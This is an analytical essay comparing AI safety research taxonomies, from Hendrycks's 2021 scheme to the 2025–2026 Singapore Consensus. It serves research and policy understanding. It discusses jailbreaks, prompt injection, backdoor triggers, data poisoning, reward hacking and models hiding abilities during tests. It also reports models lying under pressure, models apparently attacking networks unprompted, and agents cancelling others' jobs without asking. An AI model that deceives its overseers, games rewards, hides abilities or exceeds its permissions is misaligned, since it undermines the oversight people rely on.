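The early and final wordings of alignment describe an action, while the intermediate wording describes a location. The intermediate wording fits the risk formula better. ML Safety, a website for researchers, also uses it, so people who learned the scheme there may apply slightly different rules from those who learned it from the final paper.

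"Deployment hazards" is the least helpful of the three descriptions of the fourth area. An attack on a chatbot happens during deployment, but it belongs under robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues put computer security under systemic safety, though somebody might steal a model before its developer deploys it. "External" at least indicated that the hazard is outside the model.

In every version, the fourth area, systemic safety, covers only research that *applies* machine learning to hazards in a system's surroundings. A developer that puts a better lock on its server room makes its models safer, but does no systemic safety research in this sense. The category is therefore defined by the tool used as well as the location of the hazard. This restriction is understandable in a paper for machine-learning researchers, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that policy and governance will be integral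 to safe deployment.

### Where honesty belongs

A model is honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if what it asserts is correct. A model that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia could say so honestly but not truthfully. The 2021 paper discusses both properties under monitoring, because people can supervise a model more effectively when its answers reflect what it knows.

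ML Safety instead lists honesty under alignment, next to power aversion, value learning and machine ethics. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote also puts it there, on the grounds that a model that can deceive people strategically could hide its plans until nobody could stop it. But the post also repeats the original reason almost word for word, that honest outputs give human monitors a more accurate impression of what a model believes. A May 2023 summary of the work by Hendrycks and colleagues again puts accurate self-reporting under monitoring.

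Both placements are reasonable because "honesty research" includes two kinds of work. Building a lie detector is monitoring, and training a model not to lie is alignment. The distinction matters because a detector could show that a model is deceptive without making it any more honest. The post also separates honesty from truthfulness more carefully than the paper. Researchers can make a model more truthful by making it more knowledgeable, and Hendrycks wanted safety research that doesn't depend on raising general ability.

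Later evidence supports the separation. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, lists a 2025 benchmark called MASK in its *AI Safety Research*. MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. Simple methods that act on a model's internal representations improved its honesty. The paper therefore contains both kinds of honesty research, since MASK is a monitoring tool and those methods steer the model.

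### Proxy gaming under three headings

Proxy gaming is harder to assign to a single category. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce it with a story about a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money. They classify it as an alignment problem because the flaw is in the objective, but they also write that advances in robustness and monitoring are "key to mitigating proxy gaming".

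Training an AI to maximise a learned reward resembles an adversarial attack. The training tends to find outputs that the reward model badly overrates, just as an attacker looks for images that a classifier gets wrong. A reward model that resists deliberate attacks should therefore be harder to game. In the newsletter, Hendrycks gives this as the reason adversarial robustness matters for preventing the worst outcomes.

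Monitoring helps because anomaly detectors might flag an agent that is behaving unexpectedly or deceiving the people who score it, and trigger an intervention. Honest models would also be less able to win approval by deception.

So alignment is the name of the problem here, and the other two headings cover most of the proposed work. Like the earlier schemes, this one mixes faults with interventions. The May 2023 summary places reward model robustness under alignment, which suggests that even Hendrycks did not strictly separate the two.

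Goal misgeneralization also falls under both robustness and alignment. Under robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss "competent errors", such as an assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. Under alignment, they warn that the objective a system pursues may differ from the one its designers wrote, and they cite a work they also cite under robustness. By the later definitions, the assistant's error is an alignment problem if its goal is wrong and a robustness problem if an unusual request confused it, but an observer couldn't tell which from the ticket alone.

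### Overlap and layered defence

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their four areas are "interconnected and interdependent". They use the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering to argue for working on all four. In this model, each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only when a hazard gets through every layer.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues that a system with a perfectly aligned objective could still be unsafe. An extreme event could make it misgeneralise and pursue the wrong goal, so it needs robustness. A criminal could take over the ordinary software it runs on, so it also needs cybersecurity. Only monitoring would reveal malicious use or abilities that nobody has noticed. Alignment is needed too, because a misaligned system may be unsafe even if nobody attacks it and nothing unusual happens.

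In the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the 12 problems with five abstract kinds of hazard: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, rare extreme events, and adversaries and deception. For each hazard, they judge that at least one problem from every area helps. Six of the problems help against adversaries and deception, including proxy gaming from alignment and cybersecurity from systemic safety.

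If the aim is layered defence, it doesn't matter much that one piece of work could go under two headings. For example, a reward model that is hard to fool protects people equally well whether its developers classify the work as robustness or alignment.

Whether the layers fail together matters much more. Suppose a model resists 90% of attacks and a monitor catches 90% of them. If their failures are independent, 1 attack in 100 gets past both. But if developers build the monitor from the same network as the model, an attack that fools one may well fool the other. If half of the attacks that get past the model also get past the monitor, 1 attack in 20 succeeds, five times as many.

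The four headings don't show this kind of dependence. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote acknowledges that monitoring systems must be robust to adversaries, which is part of the problem. Monitoring therefore works only as well as the robustness research behind it. The post also records the objection that a monitor may detect a rogue system too late to stop it. The Swiss cheese model leaves out this possibility because it gives every layer a chance to prevent harm.

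### Adversaries without a rulebook

In 2021, most research on adversarial robustness used a narrow definition of an attack. An attacker takes an input x, such as a photograph with the correct label y, and looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier f wrong:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, where ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The second condition limits the size of the change. In one common version, no pixel may change by more than ε, so a person would hardly notice the difference. With such a limit, researchers can sometimes prove that no permitted change will fool a given classifier. But real attackers don't have to follow the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that malicious software only has to get past the detector, and doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program. They ask for research on visible attacks and on attacks that the defender has not seen before.

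Attacks on language models have since supported that advice. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user may have no part in the attack. Neither attacker has to keep δ small, since both can write whatever they like, at any length.

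A threat-based taxonomy would probably separate jailbreaks from prompt injections, because a jailbreak usually leads to misuse by the user while a prompt injection harms the user. The robustness category keeps them together, which helps researchers because both attacks exploit a model's tendency to follow text it shouldn't.

The Center for AI Safety's list shows the change. Its robustness papers from 2019 and 2020 include work on corrupted images and on natural images that fool classifiers. A July 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Carlini and others covers attacks that transfer between aligned language models. Later robustness papers cover a framework for automated attacks, "circuit breakers" meant to improve both alignment and robustness, and safeguards meant to survive tampering with a downloadable model. The formula above doesn't cover tampering with weights, because the attacker changes f instead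 of x.

The post that Hendrycks co-wrote had recommended studying images because it considered automated attacks on text models weaker than those on images, and held that defences should be tested against the strongest attacks available. That was sensible at the time, but the post also acknowledged that little knowledge seemed to carry over from images to text, and chatbots and agents need defences for text.

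AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark on the Center's list, tested agents on 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Simple jailbreak templates worked on agents, and the jailbroken agents could still carry out tasks with many steps. But leading models were also "surprisingly compliant" with malicious requests even without a jailbreak. Failing to resist a jailbreak is a robustness problem, but complying without one is closer to an alignment failure because there was no attack to resist. A test that recorded only the harm would not have distinguished the two, although the first calls for better defences and the second for better training.

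These results are for 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed now. The problem has also broadened. In May 2026, the Center published a paper on "AI betrayal", in which rivals induce an organisation's agents to work against it, and called this a serious and underexamined threat. Prompt injections and backdoors are two possible routes to such a betrayal.

### Backdoors and hidden abilities

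A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger that an attacker has chosen. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building and lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They distinguish backdoors from other attacks by timing, because an attacker inserts the backdoor during training and needs only the trigger later. The attacker can edit the weights directly or publish a few poisoned images, sentences or pieces of code where developers collect training data. Since many products rely on the same underlying model, a backdoor in that model could spread widely.

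Random testing is unlikely to find a hidden function. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and ordinary test questions will almost certainly not include the right one. Researchers therefore need tools that inspect the model or its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed testing such tools by having some researchers act as attackers who plant hidden functions and others as auditors who use the tools to look for them.

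Hendrycks hoped that this work would also help detect a model that conceals its own bad intentions. The post gives good reasons for doubt, including that a model may store behaviour it acquires by accident quite differently from a planted backdoor. Work from 2026 makes the comparison more relevant, though it doesn't remove the doubt. *Conditional misalignment* describes context-triggered misbehaviour that is very like a backdoor, except that nobody planted it and so nobody knows the trigger.

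The post also mentions the hope that people could detect malicious intent just by reading a model's chain of thought. AISI's December findings make that less likely.

A model may also have dangerous abilities that no one intended. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that large research groups scan models for abilities such as writing convincing falsehoods or running malicious code, and keep updating the tests. Leading developers and government institutes now routinely do this kind of testing. It may be the paper's most successful recommendation, though the paper's influence is hard to separate from that of others who were also moving toward such testing.

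Once a test has found a dangerous ability, they want developers to prevent it or make the model forget it. This step fits badly under monitoring because it changes the model. The Center for AI Safety lists a 2024 attempt at both the testing and the forgetting. The WMDP benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The team behind it also developed an "unlearning" method that lowered a model's score on these questions while maintaining its general abilities.

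A low score is encouraging but not conclusive because, as Hendrycks and colleagues had already noted, it may be hard to tell whether an ability has gone or is only hidden. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, and so would a model that had learned to hide what it knew. They had also anticipated that models might recognise tests and behave differently during them, citing digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while an experimenter was monitoring them and Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

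### Cyber defence

The paper rates its 12 problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Machine learning for cybersecurity is the only one with top marks for both neglectedness and tractability, meaning few people were working on it and a large effort would probably make progress. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the problem mattered because criminals could use weaknesses in ordinary software to steal or take control of AI systems, and because AI could make cyberattacks cheaper, faster and available to people without specialised skills. They called the severity of this second danger speculative.

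In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reports that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April.

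The conditions favoured the attackers because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was only $168, so an attacker with an unrestricted model of this kind could attempt 600 networks for about $100,000. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the balance might become lopsided if attackers gained many options that took negligible effort, and $168 is close to negligible for a serious criminal.

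The same test also belongs under monitoring, since it checks a model for a hazardous ability. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. A threat-based list would put all of this under cyber misuse, or under loss of control if a model attacked without being told to, as OpenAI's models apparently did in July.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on techniques that are "clearly defensive", but their suggestions meet that standard to different degrees. A program that recognises intruders or impersonators is of little direct use to an attacker, while one that finds weaknesses in code is useful to attackers as well as defenders. The intermediate version of the paper also proposed using machine learning to generate unexpected inputs to programs, a common way of finding bugs. The final version omits this without explanation, but it is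 a good example of a technique that isn't clearly defensive.

Whether a search for bugs is defensive depends mostly on what happens after they are found. The network is safer if its owner finds a weakness first and repairs it. The attacker has an advantage because a single serious weakness left unrepaired is enough for an attack. In a network of 100 machines, each with an independent 1% chance of an unrepaired weakness, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Automatic repair, which the paper also recommended, could reduce that 1% on every machine at once. If it fell to 0.1%, the chance for the whole network would be about 10%.

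Current defences also include training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting what agents can reach and monitoring what they do. The 2021 scheme classes these as alignment and monitoring. AISI's test had these safeguards turned off, so it doesn't measure how well they work. It also had no defenders of any kind, so it doesn't show how the models would fare against an AI system that watched the network for intruders. Work on such systems is the clearly defensive research the paper recommended, and repeating the test with active defenders would be the natural way to measure how well they work.

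### Forecasts for decision-makers

The other half of systemic safety has attracted less attention, at least from the people closest to the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted systems that would forecast political, economic and epidemiological events, and others that would raise questions leaders had overlooked. They suggested testing a forecaster on pivotal historical events, using only data from before each event. This condition is hard to meet with a language model, because its training text may well describe what happened next.

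*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also calls for calibrated forecasts, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If a crisis follows 30% of border disputes, a system that always forecasts 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a leader tell which disputes will lead to one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the crisis happens and 0 if it doesn't. This system scores 0.21, where lower is better. A system that forecasts 90% before every crisis and 10% before every dispute that ends peacefully scores 0.01, although it is less well calibrated.

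That difference is a problem for safety researchers who want to avoid making AI more capable in general. The post Hendrycks co-wrote recommends against the Brier score as a main measure of calibration, because it also rewards accuracy, which improves with general ability. But accuracy is most of what a leader wants from a forecast. The Center for AI Safety likewise avoids research that improves safety only by raising a model's general capabilities. This may be one reason its list has just one paper labelled "Forecasting", from June 2022. However, the label doesn't cover every relevant project, and other groups may have done more.

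The list also offers a rough check on the other areas. It has 27 technical papers released after the 2021 paper. Nine are labelled "Robustness" and six "Machine Ethics", which the ML Safety website places under alignment. None is labelled "Anomaly Detection", though the list has three papers on that topic from before 2021, and none has a cybersecurity label. Even the organisation that Hendrycks directs evidently did not use the 12 problems as a work plan.

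### The 2023 list of catastrophes

In June 2023, Hendrycks published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. It groups risks by threat into malicious use, AI race dynamics, organisational risks and rogue AIs, although race dynamics and organisational risks describe causes of disaster more than disasters. According to the Center for AI Safety, the paper provides specific hazards, illustrative stories, an ideal scenario and suggestions for reducing the danger under each heading. Its stated aim is a comprehensive understanding of the dangers.

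The arrangement probably changed because the purpose and audience changed. The 2021 paper was for machine-learning researchers. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of them to work on safety, and thought that interesting problems and professional prestige would persuade them better than philosophical arguments. The paper therefore avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hints at human extinction, sometimes with the phrase "permanent catastrophe". Sorting by intervention suits this approach because a specialist in anomaly detection can find a problem to work on without first accepting any particular account of how AI might end civilisation.

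Someone who wants to know why AI might be dangerous, but doesn't plan to do machine-learning research, will learn little from the word "monitoring". A legislator can't easily tell from the 2021 headings who might cause a disaster or how. Stories about terrorists, reckless companies and rogue systems make this clear, but they are less useful for assigning work because the same detector could help against all three.

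The 2023 headings also reveal a gap in the earlier scheme. Competition between developers is not among the 12 problems, though Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it at length in their introduction. They recall that Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and that two crashes then killed 346 people. In 2021 they addressed competition indirectly, arguing that if researchers had safety methods ready, safe systems would cost less to build, companies would have less reason to cut corners, and regulators could demand more. That may be true, but it treats competition as a reason to do all the research rather than a problem for any of it to solve. A threat-based list has to give competition its own heading, even if the remedies turn out to be treaties and laws that no machine-learning researcher can supply.

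## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and various co-authors wrote one taxonomy for machine-learning researchers and another for people who wanted to understand the dangers of AI. The Singapore Consensus had to serve both groups, as well as competing companies and governments. It sorts research mainly by when in an AI system's life the work takes place. The 2025 edition has three parts: risk assessment, development, and control after deployment. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse.

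### How the agenda was made

The first edition came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft. A committee of eight, including Dawn Song and Lan Xue, had prepared the draft by combining material from the International AI Safety Report with existing lists of priorities from OpenAI, Anthropic, NIST and others. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) coordinated the writing. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an announcement from Singapore's AI safety institute, calls the result "a living document".

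The second edition followed much the same procedure. The writers sent an update to a 14-member steering committee and to the participants in a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, who came from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared in July. Its contributors worked at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, and at government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but all took part as individuals. Some contributors to the two editions had worked on earlier taxonomies. Stuart Russell sat on both steering committees, Hendrycks contributed to both editions, and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 list and the 2021 paper, contributed to the first.

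This procedure is good at finding topics that few experts object to, but less good at ranking them. The 2026 edition acknowledges that its contributors don't all agree on how to prioritise the research, so the consensus is mostly about what belongs on the agenda. Both editions leave out policy research and concentrate on general-purpose AI, so neither would cover a crash like the one in Tempe.

The organisers also wanted rivals to cooperate. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, and both editions identify research that AI companies or countries could share in the same way, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk. However, Tegmark and colleagues note that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system may be too sensitive to share. Sorting research by stage probably makes cooperation easier, because two governments that disagree about whether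 AI could escape human control can still agree that tests should be reliable.

*Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, credits the agenda with offering a common language. Tegmark and colleagues, however, wrote that their glossary only explains how they use each term, and they did not claim that their definitions were better than anyone else's.

### Sorting by stage

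Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be. It includes benchmarks, audits, forecasts and "uplift studies", which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory procedure without AI and 15% complete it with AI, the uplift is 5 percentage points.

Development follows the steps of traditional safety engineering. Developers specify what the system should do, check that this specification meets people's needs (validation), build the system, and check that it does what they specified (verification). A system can pass verification even if its specification is bad, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that Russell and colleagues described. For example, a chatbot built to win users' approval may flatter them and encourage harmful beliefs. DeepMind's specification category is now one step in this sequence, while robustness is part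 of both building and verification.

Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary, often in a feedback loop.

Only development and control are stages. Assessment can happen at any time and is defined by its purpose. Testers who attack a model to decide whether a company may release it are assessing risk, but if they make the same attack to check the model against its specification, they are verifying it, which is part of development. The 2026 edition's coverage of system evaluations, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Societal resilience is defined by where the work is done. The Consensus therefore mixes sorting rules, as the earlier schemes did.

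### The filter that changes category

Tegmark and colleagues admit that the line between development and control depends on what counts as the system. Their example, in the caption of a Venn diagram, is an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If the system is only the language model, the filter is control because it checks the model's behaviour from outside. If the system includes the filter, building the filter is development because it is part of building the system.

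The caption gives the wrong numbers for these categories, which is almost certainly a slip and doesn't affect the reasoning. It puts the filter in Area 2 if the system is only the model, and in Area 1 if the filter is part of the system. But the same caption uses Area 1 for risk assessment, Area 2 for design and Area 3 for control, so the numbers should be 3 (control) and 2 (design).

Both editions leave it unclear whether a content filter belongs under development or control. The glossary defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, "such as user interfaces or content filters". By that definition, a filter is part of the system and belongs under development. But both editions also give as an example of control a filter that a company uses to check a chatbot's answers for unsafe text before users see them.

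Timing doesn't determine the filter's category either, since engineers build it before release and it operates afterwards. Containment also spans both categories, since the 2025 edition discusses it under control, while the 2026 edition discusses sandboxes under development, as a way to limit an agent's autonomy.

The boundary also affects test results. Suppose a model answers 10% of dangerous questions and a filter blocks 80% of those answers. Testing the model alone gives a failure rate of 10%, while testing the whole service gives 2%. Both figures are right, but readers can't compare them without knowing what each test covered. The 2026 edition sensibly calls on evaluators to document the system's version, its environment and how they tested it.

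If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the 10% figure is the one that matters, because users can run the model without the filter. One workable rule would be to count a safeguard as part of the system only if users can't remove it. The filter would then count as part of a hosted chatbot but not of an open-weight model.

Even training a model to refuse dangerous requests might not count under this rule, because users can retrain an open-weight model. According to the 2026 edition, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Removing the knowledge from the training data works better. In one experiment, models that had never seen text about biological hazards were more than ten times as resistant to learning it later as models given safeguards after pre-training. Filtering training data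 and filtering answers can both address biological weapons, but only the effect of filtering the data stays with the weights.

### Why resilience became a fourth part

The stated reason for the fourth part is that growing misuse and malfunctions show that efforts to prevent harm are not enough. The 2026 edition reports that photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, though such a large increase probably also reflects a small starting number. AI had also raised the number of vulnerabilities that people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which could help attackers or defenders, depending on who acts on the discoveries first.

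The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If such a model could help somebody make a pathogen, society would have to rely on other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The argument is weaker for other incidents. The 2026 edition also says that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and that market incentives alone did not lead companies to use those methods. These incidents are evidence that companies did not try hard enough to prevent harm, and the obvious response is to make them use the safeguards they already have.

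Most of the fourth part is older material, much of it from the 2025 section on control, where societal resilience had a single paragraph.

| Topic | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users for misuse | Control, under system monitoring | Resilience, under ecosystem monitoring |
| Tracing how people use AI; tracking hardware; identifying the origin of models and AI-made content | Control, under ecosystem monitoring | Resilience, under ecosystem monitoring |
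| Incident response | Control, under intervention and societal resilience | Resilience, with its own section |
| Verifying the identity of agents | Control, under ecosystem monitoring | Resilience, in a new section on infrastructure and institutions for agents |
| Developers' internal use of AI | No heading | Resilience, under ecosystem monitoring |
| Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful | Development, under interpretability | Control |

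User monitoring fits least well in its new category, resilience. The 2026 edition describes resilience as work "at an ecosystem level", but a company that looks for criminals among its customers is monitoring its own service. When a customer repeatedly asks a chatbot for help with malware, the classifier that blocks each answer counts as control, while the system that detects the pattern and flags the account counts as resilience, although both may process the same messages. User monitoring is also meant to prevent harm rather than help society recover from it.

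The new part, resilience, includes work that would be hard to place elsewhere. It is broader than the systemic safety of 2021, which covered only applications of machine learning. It includes teaching the public to recognise AI scams, helping institutions recover from disruption, and designing contracts and reputation systems for agents. Some of this work is difficult to separate from the policy research that the Consensus excludes.

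### Seven policy areas and four parts

The 2026 edition lists research priorities for seven policy areas and cites the sections of the report that cover them. For each area, the table below gives the number of citations to sections in each of the four parts, including repeats.

| Policy area | Assessment | Development | Control | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 2: models of likely attacks, harder tests | 1: retraining open models to see what harm they could do | 0 | 3: faster repairs, monitoring groups of agents, incident reports |
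| Biological and chemical security | 2: uplift studies, risk thresholds | 2: filtering training data, removing dangerous knowledge | 0 | 1: screening DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | 1: measuring how often harm occurs | 3: filtering training data, removing the ability to make such images | 0 | 1: detection and watermarks |
| Mental health and consumer protection | 3: broad checks before release, trials with users, procedures for raising concerns | 1: preventing sycophancy | 0 | 2: identifying vulnerable users, incident reports |
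| AI agents in the economy | 1: more realistic benchmarks | 4: safe design, sandboxes, defences against hijacking, red-teaming groups of agents | 1: monitoring and intervening in real time | 1: identifying agents |
| Open-weight models | 0 | 4: worst-case tests, filtering training data, removing dangerous knowledge | 0 | 2: tracing models, preparing for misuse |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | 3: tests that models can't game, red lines, access for outsiders | 0 | 3: checking AI overseers, readable reasoning, non-agentic guardrails | 1: measuring automated research inside companies |
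| **Total citations** | **12** | **15** | **4** | **11** |

Resilience appears in all seven areas, assessment and development in six each, and control in two. No area relies on one part alone. Work on open-weight models is mostly development, because developers lose control of the weights on release. Work on loss of control relies equally on assessment and control. For cyber misuse, half the citations are to resilience.

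The rows mix threats with kinds of technology. Cyber misuse and loss of control are harms, or routes to harm, while open-weight models and agents are technologies that could be involved in several of the other rows. A cyberattack using an open-weight agent, for example, would fit three rows.

The 2026 edition also lists five priorities that recur across every area: agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside evaluators, safety within organisations, shared incident reporting, and hardware that can prove how it is being used. Counted on their own, these priorities cite assessment three times, resilience twice, control once and development never. If they apply to every area, then every area needs assessment, control and resilience, and the only zero left in the table is development for loss of control.

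### What the counts measure

The remaining zero is misleading because the 2026 edition elsewhere calls for new methods of both alignment and control to deal with AI systems that undermine oversight, and its section on specification discusses reward hacking and sabotage. A policymaker who read only the list for loss of control might conclude that training models not to resist people is unimportant.

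Two of the other zeros are also doubtful. Open-weight models have no assessment priorities, but one of their development priorities is to test what a model could do after somebody deliberately retrains it. This counts as development only because the report puts nearly everything about open-weight models in one section there. If the priorities were sorted by action, this one and the only development priority for cyber misuse would both count as assessment. Assessment would then appear in all seven areas and development in five. The zero for control under cyber misuse conflicts with the executive summary, which refers readers concerned about misuse to the sections on development, control and resilience.

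The low total for control is partly a result of the 2026 reorganisation. In 2025, most of the topics now under resilience belonged to control. If resilience were merged back into control, control would appear in every area and have 15 citations, the same as development. Control also has only two sections that a priority could cite, while development has 11.

The list never cites the sections on interpretability, honesty, mathematical verification or trustworthy interaction between agents, but some of the seven areas may still need that research. Interpretability, for example, might help with several threats, and a general method is easy to leave out of a list of specific priorities. At least one reference is also mistaken. The priority for identifying agents cites ecosystem monitoring, but the report covers the subject in its section on infrastructure for agents.

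Even an accurate index would not show which work is most needed. On child safety, the 2026 edition says that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. Development has three of that area's five citations, but persuading companies to use an existing filter might protect more children than inventing another. Measuring need would require estimates of how much harm each kind of work could prevent and how much of that work already exists. The counts are better evidence of what the authors chose to emphasise. A filled cell shows that they saw a use for that kind of work, but an empty cell is only weak evidence that they saw none.

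The companion report on agents, published with the 2026 edition, matches threats to interventions more neatly, pairing each of ten hazards with its own principle. This is partly because many of the hazards are just the absence of the remedy. For example, the principle of auditability addresses the hazard that nobody records what agents do. Such a list is useful to a company checking its precautions, but it can't reveal a threat that has no known remedy.

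### Where failures of agent teams belong

Teams of AI agents are a hard case for the scheme, because a team can fail even when each agent does its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

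No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27:

average cost = (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients, at best half of those with sepsis. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Teams usually did worse on safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A safety test of a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team of the same agents will behave, and a team's good result on one task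 may not carry over to another.

Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when each witness to an accident assumes that somebody else will call for help. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points.

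This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, though an AI model labelled the behaviours and had access to each program's performance. The explanation also worked less well for the news task. All the agents were Claude models. The goals conflicted by design, so a team with a low safety score may simply have given more weight to the budget.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file.

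*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with groups of agents that each served a different person but shared something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. When agents serving researchers shared a computing budget, groups running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while the single agent reached 64%. Larger groups often did little. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of the agents in groups of four took some action, but only 25% did in groups of 16. Some models also cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking.

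The 2026 edition addresses both situations. Its discussion of development distinguishes teams of agents that serve one user from agents that serve people with different interests. It also discusses interacting agents under assessment, red-teaming and resilience. The companion report makes "multi-agent stability" one of its ten principles. It places this principle under testing and deployment, although its advice to developers, to set rules for how agents delegate work, concerns design. The report acknowledges that its stages are not rigid or mutually exclusive.

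The safety lead is hard to place for the same reason as the bioweapons filter. If each agent is a system, the lead is an outside check that can step in when something goes wrong, so it belongs under control. If the whole team is the system, appointing a lead is a design decision, so it belongs under development. Development seems the better choice for teams that serve one user, because one developer can choose all the agents and decide how they work together.

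Agents that serve different people may have no such developer. Paliskara and colleagues found that one effective remedy was a check, built into the shared platform, that makes an agent read the others' messages before it commits to anything. This check fits best under resilience, with the other infrastructure for agents, even when the task is as small as a group food order.

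## How papers, laboratories and funders divide the work

Few researchers state which taxonomy they follow, so the evidence of how they divide the work has to come from their papers, plans and benchmarks. The largest count of papers so far is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which sorts six years of conference papers by subject, method and kind of harm. Silva argues that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people and sorted the papers to test this, but the data also show which interventions researchers chose to study.

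### Counting conference papers

Silva collected papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, of which 69,290 had a usable abstract. A language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. In unclear cases, it had to choose safety or ethics, so that a later check could remove mistakes. This first pass kept 3,172 safety papers. A second version of the model then judged how central safety was to each one, and Silva dropped the papers in which safety was only a minor topic. That left 2,182 papers, each with one main subdomain out of 19.

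A model from another developer repeated both steps on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass, and 85% of the time on a paper's group of subdomains. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough, but that figure is less impressive than it looks, because most papers pass the test. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

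Here κ was 0.46, and two models guessing at the same overall rates would have agreed about 72% of the time. One author checked 131 disagreements of all kinds and agreed with the study's labels in 96. The division into subdomains is therefore fairly reliable, but the total number of safety papers is less certain. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

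Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The mix of safety papers also changed. The paper counts in this table are calculated from the shares and are approximate.

| Group | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% | 6 | 769 |
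| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of ideal agents) | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |

Silva writes that agent foundations almost disappeared. Its share of the field did, but the number of papers barely changed. Interpretability's share also fell, even though its number of papers grew about 22-fold. Both shares fell because newcomers mostly chose other subjects, not because researchers abandoned these two. The 2020 shares are also imprecise, because a single paper accounted for about 3 percentage points that year.

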